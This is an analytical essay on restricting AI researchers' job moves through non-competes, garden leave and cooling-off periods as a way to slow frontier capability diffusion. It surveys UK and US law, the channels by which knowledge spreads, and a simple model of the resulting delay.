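# Restricting AI Researchers' Job Moves to Slow the Spread of Frontier Capabilities

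## The question and the kinds of restraint

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. When their researchers change employers, they take with them knowledge of how the strongest systems work. Some of this knowledge consists of algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same computing power or data. Some is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work, which spreads mainly through people because it is hard to write down.

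When such knowledge reaches a second lab, that lab comes closer to building what only the first could build before. This spread of ability is called capability diffusion, and it shortens the first lab's lead in time over the next. Should governments, or the labs themselves, slow this diffusion by limiting when and where researchers may take their next job?

The case for restricting researchers' job moves starts with the race between labs. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* describes researchers who worry that labs racing to build the best model may not leave enough time to test systems, find risks or put security in place. If departing staff help rivals keep up, then making each of them wait six months or a year before joining a rival would preserve the leading lab's advantage, and a lab with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to allow more time for testing.

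The opposite answer is to let researchers change jobs freely. Those who move take their knowledge of safety practices with them, as well as their knowledge of capabilities. Managers also have more reason to listen to objections when their staff can leave for a competitor. A restraint would strengthen whichever lab was ahead, whether or not it was careful.

Hardly anyone has written on exactly this question. The arguments about racing come from one literature, and the evidence on what happens when workers cannot change jobs comes from studies of wages, start-ups and trade secrets that were done for other purposes. Every connection between the two is therefore an inference.

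When Edward Hughes left Google DeepMind to co-found Inherent, a London AI start-up, he first had to wait three months. *The career costs of non-competes* (2026), a Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, quotes him comparing the wait to buying a great striker who then sits on the bench while every other team plays. He says such restrictions could leave fast-growing companies a "generation" behind their Californian competitors. Someone who wants to slow the spread of AI capabilities would see the same wait as a mild version of the policy working as intended. Hughes's company has since co-ordinated a letter in which more than 20 founders asked the British prime minister to ban lengthy restrictions of this kind.

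### What each restraint blocks

The table lists several quite different kinds of restraint, ordered from the one that restricts only information to those that limit where a person may go.

| Restraint | What it blocks | What stays open | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Revealing or using confidential information | Any job | Employer, by contract |
| Non-compete | Joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving | Work outside the field | Employer, by contract |
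| Garden leave | All work for anyone else, for a set time, on full pay | Nothing until it ends | Employer, by contract |
| Cooling-off period | A specified kind of next job, until a required gap has passed | Other jobs | Employer by contract, or the state by law |
| No-poach agreement | Hiring or recruiting between the firms that agreed | Jobs at other firms | Two or more employers |
| State controls on people | Crossing a border, or access to a controlled model or technology | Depends on the rule and on nationality | Government |

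A worker bound by an NDA can still join a rival immediately. NDAs usually work alongside trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the two work when no other restraint is available. According to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq, Apple alleges that OpenAI poached senior hardware staff who kept and used confidential designs and supplier data. Apple could not stop these people from taking the jobs, but it could sue over the information they allegedly took.

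That remedy works better for files than for know-how. *UK Non-Competes* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin Procter, points out that commercially sensitive knowledge can be difficult to separate from an employee's accumulated experience, so a time-limited non-compete may be justified where narrower terms would not protect enough. An AI researcher who remembers which training approaches failed may steer a new team away from them without disclosing anything a court could identify as a secret. A non-compete avoids the need to separate secrets from experience by keeping the researcher out of the rival firm for a while.

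Non-competes vary widely in length. In Britain, about 5 million employees have one, typically for around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Portfolio managers at top London hedge funds often face 18 months to two years, The Irish Times reports. Most non-competes are paired with an NDA, but the pair does not necessarily protect trade secrets any better than the NDA alone, according to an OECD working paper by Dan Andrews and Andrea Garnero, as relayed by the blog Conversable Economist. If that holds for AI labs too, a non-compete adds little to secrecy. It would be surprising if it held fully, since so much of a researcher's value is tacit knowledge, but a survey of whole economies cannot settle the point.

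Garden leave, like a non-compete, delays a new hire's arrival at a rival, but the worker remains an employee and draws a salary. People sitting out a non-compete in the UK usually get nothing. Because the employer pays for each month of garden leave, it has some reason to keep the delay short. Contracts can also impose one period after another. Damien Couture, a quantitative trader, had already served 12 months' notice when his old firm, Jump Trading, insisted on a further non-compete of up to a year. Google DeepMind has used terms of up to a year for some UK staff, part of them on pay, according to TechRider.ro's *Google plătește unii angajați din domeniul AI să nu facă nimic* (2025), which cites Business Insider.

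"Cooling-off period" is the broadest of these terms and covers any required gap between one job and a specified kind of next job. It matters here because a legislature can impose one, which would bind even researchers who never agreed to it. The employer could not waive a statutory gap as a favour or sell a waiver to a competitor.

Employers make a no-poach agreement with each other, so the researcher has not signed it and may not know it exists. US antitrust authorities target such agreements for enforcement. A "no-raiding" clause, which is easily confused with a no-poach agreement, is a worker's promise not to recruit former colleagues after leaving. A government may also restrict researchers' foreign travel, or treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which US rules call a deemed export.

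Some lab contracts also contain a non-disparagement clause, which stops a person from criticising the employer but does not limit job moves. Andreas Kirsch, a former DeepMind scientist, found one with no end date in a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google has since told staff that it will not enforce the clause against people who leave. A proposal to restrict job moves need not include such a clause, and would be worse if it did.

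### Where a job restraint can operate today

Most American frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where non-competes have been void since 1872. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids every contract that restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. It applies to employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", a phrase the legislature added with effect from 2024. A lab therefore could not lawfully adopt the most obvious compromise, a short non-compete for only the twenty people who know its most sensitive methods.

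The ban has exceptions, chiefly for the sale or dissolution of a business, so a founder who sells a start-up to a larger lab may still be bound. California has otherwise been widening the ban's reach. The companion section, reproduced on Casemine as *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*, makes banned contracts unenforceable regardless of where and when the parties signed them, and forbids employers to try to enforce them. Bloomberg Government's *California's Noncompete Law Has Immediate Effects for Business* (2024) explains that workers who successfully challenge a clause can now seek damages and legal fees, and that an agreement valid in another state becomes invalid when the employee moves to California. As worded, the section also covers a contract signed in London, though an English court might well disagree.

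Most other US states enforce a non-compete that is reasonable in length and area, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Florida now allows non-competes of up to four years, after lobbying by the hedge fund Citadel. ArentFox Schiff's *2025 Trade Secrets End Of Year Report* (2026) notes that the Florida law applies to highly paid workers based there and raises hard questions about enforcement across state lines. In principle, a lab that wanted long restraints could hire in Florida, but its researchers could still move to San Francisco.

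There is no federal ban on non-competes, and California's own ban does not depend on one. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, issued a rule that would have barred most non-competes nationwide, but a federal court in Texas blocked it on 20 August, before it took effect. The judge, Ada Brown, found that the FTC lacked the authority to make substantive rules of this kind, as the law firm Rumberger | Kirk's *Our Newest Toothless Tiger* (2025) recounts. The ruling did not decide the merits of non-competes. The FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals on 5 September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

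The UK is the main place where a frontier lab can restrict researchers' job moves by contract. Even there, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. According to Goodwin Procter, the restriction must go no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information or customer relationships. English law sets no maximum length and does not generally require employers to pay workers during the restriction, but the Department for Business and Trade expects courts to accept restrictions longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

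A clause can keep people from changing jobs whether or not a court would enforce it. The department worries that workers comply with clauses that look binding, because a legal challenge is expensive and the loser generally pays the winner's costs. Couture spent almost £1 million defending himself before he settled. A researcher with a weak clause who doesn't want to go to court may wait until it expires, so UK contracts delay moves more than the legal test suggests.

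Britain is now moving towards California's approach to non-competes. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop non-competes from being a barrier to hiring for promising start-ups, in AI among other sectors. The autumn Budget confirmed that the change will apply across the economy. As A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) observes, it left open whether the government will choose a ban, a cap on length or a salary threshold. A detailed position should follow in early 2027. Technology firms pushed for the reform, and financial firms oppose it.

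Restricting AI researchers' job moves would therefore reverse California's law, the direction of policy in Britain, and the reasoning behind both. The Department for Business and Trade lists the "diffusion of skills and ideas between companies" among the benefits of a ban on non-compete clauses. People who want to slow frontier AI agree that mobility spreads skills and ideas, but they consider this a drawback.

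The obstacle depends on the instrument. Section 16600 voids contracts, so it would not apply to a cooling-off period set by federal statute. But a lab in San Francisco cannot introduce the policy on its own by changing its employment terms, and a lab in London may soon be much less able to do so.

### Private purpose and public purpose

Firms use these terms to protect their profits. Amy Bird, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told the Financial Times that non-competes reassure firms that people will not leave and set up a rival with the intellectual property they have gained. That reassurance may also lead firms to train their staff more and share more information internally. A lab can want to keep its former researchers away from competitors without thinking that the technology should advance more slowly, and can want to go as fast as possible itself.

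The law has developed around that private purpose. Mondaq's *Non-competes*, in setting out the case for leaving the law alone, says that English courts have spent some 300 years weighing the individual's freedom to build a career, the wider economy's benefit from a free market in services, and the organisation's right to protect its investments. The only public interest in that balance is the benefit of open markets, which favours letting people move. The test has no obvious place for an employer's argument that the world would be safer if a researcher stayed at home for a year.

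Slowing AI for the public's sake nonetheless has serious support. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary, July 2026) reports that staff at nearly a dozen companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked for "technical and governance tools" in general, which might include limits on job moves, but their support for pacing does not establish that they support such limits.

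A restraint meant to slow the spread of frontier capabilities would cover different people from one meant to protect a company's commercial interests. A company has commercial reasons to keep a good safety researcher, just as it does an engineer who makes training cheaper, but the public has an interest in letting the safety researcher's methods spread. A lab far behind the leaders can also have trade secrets worth protecting, but preventing its staff from leaving would do little to slow the spread of frontier capabilities.

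A public restriction would also change who decides on exceptions. Under a private contract, the employer can sensibly release someone early when its own interests are safe. Greg Wilk, now chief technology officer of the energy start-up Fuse, had his 18-month non-compete reduced to six months of garden leave because he was changing industry. Under a public restriction, a lab with the same discretion might trade researchers with a rival whenever both stood to gain, and the knowledge would spread anyway, so someone outside the lab would need a say.

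A government also has a heavier burden of proof than an employer. An employer in an English court has to show that it has a legitimate interest to protect and that the clause goes no further than necessary. A government that restrains researchers to slow a technology has to show that the delay makes harm less likely, and by enough to justify restricting people who have done nothing wrong and the firms that want to hire them. It also has to explain why the leading lab should get a longer commercial advantage, which it would have whether or not it used the extra months to work on safety.

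## What a departing researcher takes to the next lab

Restricting job moves can slow the spread of only the knowledge that people carry. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. Neither could lawfully bring Google's code or data. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that labs instead prize the top researchers because they can tell which ideas are worth trying, have already run experiments on a huge scale, and can persuade other talented people to join them.

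### What the researcher knows

Ideas are the easiest thing for a departing researcher to take. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that some methods can be explained in a few sentences, while others are training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. A method's size is a poor guide to its value. For example, the transformer is the network design behind today's language models, yet its concept is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

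A lab can learn an idea from a new hire long before it has a better model. Suppose a researcher tells her new colleagues that, for a fixed amount of computing power, her old lab did better with a smaller model and more data. They can understand this in an hour, but they then have to test it on small models, check whether it holds for their own data, and build it into the next large training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that such a run might take three months.

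Knowing what failed may be worth as much as knowing what worked. Labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI, and many of these fail. A newcomer who remembers that a promising method stopped working at larger scale can save the new lab the cost of repeating the experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognise that what they know is proprietary.

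Running a large training job depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The job occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and when the error jumps, someone has to decide whether to wait, restart from an earlier point or check the hardware. A manual helps only with faults its author has met. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, argued that a person with passive access to everything inside a lab would gain less than one who could run experiments there and learn from them. If that is right, a new employer cannot acquire the skill by debriefing a researcher for a day. It has to put her to work on its own runs, where some of what she knows about her old lab's software and chips will no longer apply.

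A researcher also knows what the old lab plans to do next, which can help a rival redirect its effort. This knowledge goes out of date fastest, because each release reveals some of it. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Anyone who left during those months could have told a new employer that the larger model was strikingly better. Even without an explanation of how to build one, that would have helped the employer decide where to put its people and chips.

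### What stays behind

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, so the new lab has to supply these. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but would have had an advantage in every language model they went on to train. Having one finished model would not give them that advantage.

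Epoch AI judges that a company with a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power probably cannot make up the difference by copying methods, partly because the larger labs copy too. A new method is most useful to a lab that already has the chips to exploit it, so the moves that matter most at the frontier are likely to be those among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a few others. A move to a poorly equipped lab could still matter, since that lab could pass the method on to someone with more chips.

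A team's joint skill also stays behind when one person leaves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* observes that research programmes depend on trust and on people who have worked together for a long time. The person leaving has also seen only part of the work. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive. Stricter separation between projects, the central defence in the RAND framework, would reduce that share.

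A lab can overcome both limits by hiring a group. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, built a team of about 60 for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, including 20 people from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI. Colleagues who move together can each bring a different part of the old lab's methods, and they already know how to work with one another. One or two important hires can have the same effect more slowly, because they often attract others.

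### How many researchers move

Public counts of these moves vary widely. In late August 2026, Keenable, an automated web-research service, produced four lists in answer to nearly the same question about moves since early 2025. *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) lists 21 moves, and *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) lists 27. *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) lists 43 moves by 38 people, and *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) lists 51.

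The lists differ partly because they cover somewhat different sets of labs, but they also disagree about moves between the same two labs. For moves from OpenAI to Meta, the shortest list has seven people, while two of the others have twelve. For moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, one list has three researchers and another has five. Software compiled the lists from public sources, and Keenable does not check the results. People whose moves make news are most likely to appear, so an engineer who changes jobs without an announcement is probably missing from all four.

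The lists do agree on the broad pattern. Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI in the middle of 2025, and at least three people went the other way that August. A year later, several researchers left Google DeepMind within weeks of one another, most of them for Anthropic. Thinking Machines hired from the large labs, and some of its staff later went back to them. Lilian Weng, who left in the summer of 2026, was its fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

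True movement is probably much larger than any of these lists suggests. Nolan reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78, OpenAI 67 and Meta 64. These figures cover more than researchers and do not show where people went. SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind engineers the ratio was almost eleven to one. These ratios do not show how many people moved. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, about eight times the number of moves in the longest of Keenable's lists.

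*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses far better data, but for an earlier period. It draws on about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10 per cent of firms that attracted the most AI workers received 73 per cent of these moves in 2022, up from about 56 per cent in 2010. Firms more central to this network later had higher market valuations than their number of AI staff would predict, by about 2.3 per cent for each standard deviation of centrality.

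That result fits the idea that hires bring valuable knowledge with them, but a simpler explanation could also be that people want to join firms that are already doing well. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on engineers who carried tacit know-how between firms, but their own data cover job changes and company values, not the transfer of methods. The network also includes AI staff at Walmart and General Motors, and it ends before most of the current race between frontier labs.

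### Routes that need no new job

Publication can spread a method to everyone at once. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines nine models similar to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Cottier (2022) writes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that developers at first reached that level through incremental research, making small modifications to known methods. Open publication became the main route in May 2022, with the release of a comparable model, OPT-175B. Getting enough computing power was the greatest obstacle throughout. This history suggests that capabilities can spread without researchers changing jobs, but labs have since become more secretive, so publication probably accounts for less of the diffusion at the frontier now.

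Much of what labs do not publish spreads through conversation. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally volunteer things to him that look like leaks of important proprietary information. A non-compete does not prevent this, since nobody has changed jobs. An NDA forbids it but is hard to enforce against a remark at a party. A ban on hiring might even cause more information to spread this way, if rivals who cannot recruit a researcher try harder to talk to her.

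Theft can overlap with hiring or happen without it. In 2025 US prosecutors released an indictment alleging that a Chinese national uploaded proprietary technical information from a large American technology firm and left to start his own company. A non-compete might have delayed the start-up but would not have stopped the upload. Intruders can also steal secrets without an employee's help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that labs guard their algorithmic secrets no better than ordinary start-ups.

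A rival can also learn from a released model by collecting its answers and training on them, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly gathered at least 10 million exchanges. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, which would make it the strongest of the catch-up methods its essay considers. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, and it transfers abilities without revealing the whole method that produced them.

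Finally, two labs may find the same thing independently. They have similar chips, read the same papers and run into the same problems. News of a rival's success speeds up rediscovery, because managers become willing to spend on an approach once they know it can work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible.

### How long a method stays exclusive

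The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Buck dates the work behind it to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. By 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which matched several of o1's benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the two releases 4.3 months apart. Counting from November 2023, OpenAI was ahead of DeepSeek for about 14 months and kept its work secret for roughly ten of them.

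OpenAI's researchers were free to join competitors during those ten months, and some did, yet no competitor released a comparable model before OpenAI did. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method. According to word of mouth cited in the Epoch AI essay, Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement.

If both rumours are true, a public demonstration did more to spread the capability in a fortnight than an open job market had done in most of a year. That would be evidence against hiring having played a large role, at least in this case. The evidence is weak because both accounts are hearsay, and Anthropic could already have been working on something similar, perhaps with help from people it had hired.

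Rival labs may have learned the Chinchilla scaling laws without hiring anyone from Google DeepMind, which published them in 2022. The laws are rules for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before publication, but he does not explain how. A former DeepMind employee or a friend could have told them, but both labs were running experiments from which they could have worked out the rules themselves.

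Outsiders can sometimes come close to matching a system without help from an insider. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within about seven months, using only a broad description of the design. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. Someone from DeepMind might have helped close that gap, but Epoch AI estimates that the academics also used roughly half as much computing power, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to missing know-how.

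Rivals now catch up faster on test scores than they once did. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of overall capability for about a year, and o1 led it for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since February 2024, the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, take longer to catch up. *How far behind are open models?* finds them 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which are harder to train for. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an earlier average of three months. These figures measure how soon someone else reached the same score. A lab can do that with a different method or more chips, so the figures don't show how long the original method stayed secret.

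### How much of the spread is due to hiring

Nobody has measured how much of the spread of AI capabilities comes from hiring. An Epoch AI essay lists hiring alongside gossip and reconstruction from public information, but does not estimate how much each contributes. It also cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. That estimate covers companies in general and combines every route by which knowledge spreads.

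Buck offers the closest thing to a numerical estimate of what insiders know. He guesses that joining a frontier lab would help him about as much as learning now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months, and the median answer from the lab employees he asked was similar. But he was estimating how much it would help him make AI go well, and he considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose. He also hears an unusual amount of gossip already. So a competitor trying to train a better model would probably value a new hire's knowledge more highly than he does.

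A proper measurement would require knowing when each lab first had a given method and who had joined from labs that already had it. The labs could compile this information from their own files, but they have little reason to share it with each other or the public. Without it, we can only reason about which methods depend on hiring to spread.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish insights that outsiders can detect from those that leave no trace in a finished model. The idea of a reasoning model was easy to notice once o1 was on sale, so rivals could start work on it without recruiting anyone from OpenAI. Outsiders might never notice a change that halves the cost of training. Hiring probably matters most for hidden methods, especially when they take practice to get right and no other lab is close to finding them.

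## How much delay a restraint can buy

Google DeepMind in London is the largest known case of a frontier lab keeping researchers from joining rivals. Former employees told Business Insider, as TechSpot reports, that the terms vary with seniority and role. People working on high-profile projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, often have to wait six months before joining a rival, and senior researchers may have to wait a year. Some spend that time on garden leave at full pay.

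Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice-president of AI at Microsoft, complained about these terms on X on 26 March 2025. He wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape a notice period or a non-compete. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes him calling the practice an "abuse of power" and telling staff not to sign. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". It did not say how many people they covered.

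De Freitas was not a neutral source, since he worked for a competitor and some of the people who wrote to him wanted jobs. Still, the fact that people asked for his advice suggests they did not feel free to ignore the clauses. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* suggests that experienced AI staff are in enough demand to refuse such contracts. If so, the clauses may not bind some of the people whose knowledge matters most.

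Notice periods and non-competes do not delay the spread of knowledge equally. A researcher working out her notice may still see new results every day, so the notice period slows the spread only if the lab cuts off her access. If the lab sends her home on the day she resigns, the delay lasts the full notice period.

The terms still seem to be in force. John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic in June 2026. According to unnamed Bloomberg sources relayed in The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*, he will not start there before 2027 because of long British non-competes, which would be a wait of more than six months. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that Jumper himself mentioned only "taking some time to recharge", and both explanations may be true. Google changed its contracts for new hires in autumn 2026,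 but the statement quoted by IBTimes UK concerns criticism of the company and does not mention non-competes.

Many of the researchers who leave DeepMind still join its closest competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026. Of these, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki counts staff worldwide, including those in California, where non-competes are void. For staff elsewhere, the restraint mostly delays their arrival at a rival. Their knowledge may get there before they do, because it can spread by other routes while they wait.

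### A model of the added delay

The model below is this reference's own illustration of how the length of a restraint interacts with the other routes. Its results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose one lab has found a new method and a rival has not. The rival can get the method through people it hires, at an average rate of h times a year, or through all other channels, such as gossip, theft and independent discovery, at a combined average rate of r times a year. With no restraint, the rival waits 1/(h + r) years on average. If h and r add up to 3, the average wait is four months.

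Now suppose that everyone who leaves the first lab must sit out g years. For the first g years after the discovery, no hire can bring the method over, and only the other channels operate. The leave then adds an average delay, in years, of:

(1 − e^(−rg)) × h / (r(h + r))

The second part, h / (r(h + r)), is the average delay from a permanent ban on hiring. It equals 1/r, the average wait when only the other channels work, minus 1/(h + r), the average wait when hiring works too. The first part, 1 − e^(−rg), is the chance that the method arrives through another channel before the leave ends. If it does, the leave delays the rival as long as a permanent ban would have. Otherwise, hiring resumes and the rival avoids the further delay that a permanent ban would have caused.

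For example, if hiring accounts for half of the spread, h and r are both 1.5. A permanent ban would double the average wait from four months to eight. One year of leave would add 3.1 months, or 78 per cent of the increase from a permanent ban.

The table gives the added delay in months, starting from a four-month lag. The three shares are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Share of the spread that hiring carries | Three months' leave | Six months' leave | One year's leave | Permanent ban |
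|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 16 |

In the middle row, keeping each researcher from working at the rival for a year delays the rival by about three months. The first six months of leave add 2.1 months of delay, while the next six add only 1.0. If hiring accounts for a fifth of the spread, the second six months add almost nothing. A long restraint is worthwhile only in the bottom row, where other routes are so slow that the rival probably still lacks the capability when the leave ends.

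A restraint on one researcher could protect hidden methods for many months, but it would probably do almost nothing to protect ideas that show in a finished product.

Exempting some of the people who move shortens the delay by more than their share of the movers. In the 50 per cent case, exempting half of them cuts the delay from one year of leave from 3.1 months to 1.2. The exempt half can still take the method to the rival while the others wait, and one of them might have brought it first anyway. DeepMind could face a similar gap, since TechSpot reports that some of its UK staff have considered moving to California to escape their clauses. A rule that bound only London staff would have the same weakness if their Californian colleagues knew the same methods.

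Closing the other routes makes leave more effective. If a lab could halve r in the 50 per cent case, one year of leave would add 5.6 months instead of 3.1, on top of the 1.3 months gained from the tighter secrecy. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. An embargo affects only one route, publication, so it would probably reduce r by much less than half.

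### How long the lag is

The four-month starting lag comes from Epoch AI, which found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It stands in for the unknown lag between frontier labs, but imperfectly, because developers of open models may also lack chips, a shortage that hiring rules would not change.

Other measurements give both shorter and longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GPT-5.4 had been out for 3.4 months when the open model GLM-5.2 matched it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* suggest a general lag of eight months or more.

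A longer lag increases the added delay, but less than proportionally, because when ideas spread slowly the leave is more likely to run out before the rival gets the method by any route. With hiring at 50 per cent and one year of leave, a lag of 6.5 months gives an added delay of 3.9 months, and a lag of eight months gives 4.2. If the usual lag between the leading labs were only seven weeks, the recent median time in first place on Epoch AI's index, the same leave would add about 1.6 months.

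A larger problem is that any measured lag includes building time. The model counts the whole four months as waiting for the idea, but a rival that has the idea must still test it and train a new AI model. If a training run takes three of the four months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the wait for the idea is only one month. One year of leave would then add about one month in the 50 per cent case, and a permanent ban would add no more than that. The 3.1-month figure is therefore on the high side for ideas that spread quickly.

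This estimate could still be too low for well-kept secrets. If the lag were 14 months, as DeepSeek's was on o1, and half the spread happened through hiring, one year of leave would add 4.9 months. Cases like this offer the best support for long restraints, although hiring does not seem to have been the main way o1's capabilities spread.

### What the delay is worth in capability

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the 3.1-month delay in the middle of the table would leave the rival a little under 4 points behind. This is about the same as the 3.7-point gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.2, released four months later.

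If hiring accounts for 20 per cent of the spread of capabilities, one year of leave makes a difference of about 1 point. That is well within the margin of error for a single model, since Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158, with a range from 155 to 166. If hiring accounts for 80 per cent, the difference is 8 to 9 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The conversion is rough. The Epoch AI analysis that finds a four-month lag also finds an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 to 15 points a year. Scaling from the 8-point gap instead would make 3.1 months equal to about 6 points. Both figures also assume that the method matters as much to the rival's progress as everything else it is working on. Most single methods matter much less, so delaying one for three months would set the rival back by only a fraction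 of three months' progress. The full figure would apply if the restraint delayed all new methods from the leader.

### What the model leaves out

*Knowledge ages during leave.* In the model, a method is equally useful whenever it arrives, but in practice it may be obsolete by the time the researcher's leave ends. A researcher who stopped work when GPT-5 came out and returned a year later would have missed the development of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A former DeepMind employee quoted by TechSpot called a year "forever in AI". Xataka On's *Google DeepMind Has Made the Dream of Some Employees a Reality* describes people on leave as losing relevance. Both are opinions, and neither source measures how fast the knowledge loses value.

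Some kinds of knowledge probably go out of date much faster than others. The old lab's plans and latest experimental results may be of little use after a year, while judgement about how to run large experiments should last longer, though it fades without practice. For short-lived knowledge, the model understates the effect of leave, because the rival may never receive the information while it is still useful. But long restraints are also harder to justify for such knowledge. If the old lab replaces a method after six months, keeping someone on leave for another six to protect it achieves very little.

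Gardening leave is an imprecise tool because part of what a researcher retains through it is general skill. The old lab can't claim that skill as a secret, yet the new lab can't use it until the leave ends. A year of leave may do more to waste a talented researcher's time than to protect the particular methods she knows.

*People may leave earlier.* A researcher who would have moved to a rival next summer, but expects to have to sit out a year, could resign this summer and arrive on the same date. The rival would still get less than it would have without the restraint, because she would know nothing of her old lab's work during that year. But the old lab would lose a year of her work, and she would have more reason to leave just before joining a project that would make the lab less willing to release her.

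*Some moves never happen.* In the model, restraints delay moves but never cancel them. Former DeepMind staff, however, described missing out on jobs at start-ups that would not wait for them. For a rival that loses a hire altogether, the permanent-ban column is more accurate. Using it raises the delay by less than a month in the first two rows and would make a large difference only in the bottom row. Studies of other industries can help show how often non-competes stop people from moving.

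*Other channels may speed up.* Labs that cannot hire the people they want may put more effort into the other channels, which would raise r and shorten the delay. The model holds r fixed, so it would overstate the delay in that case.

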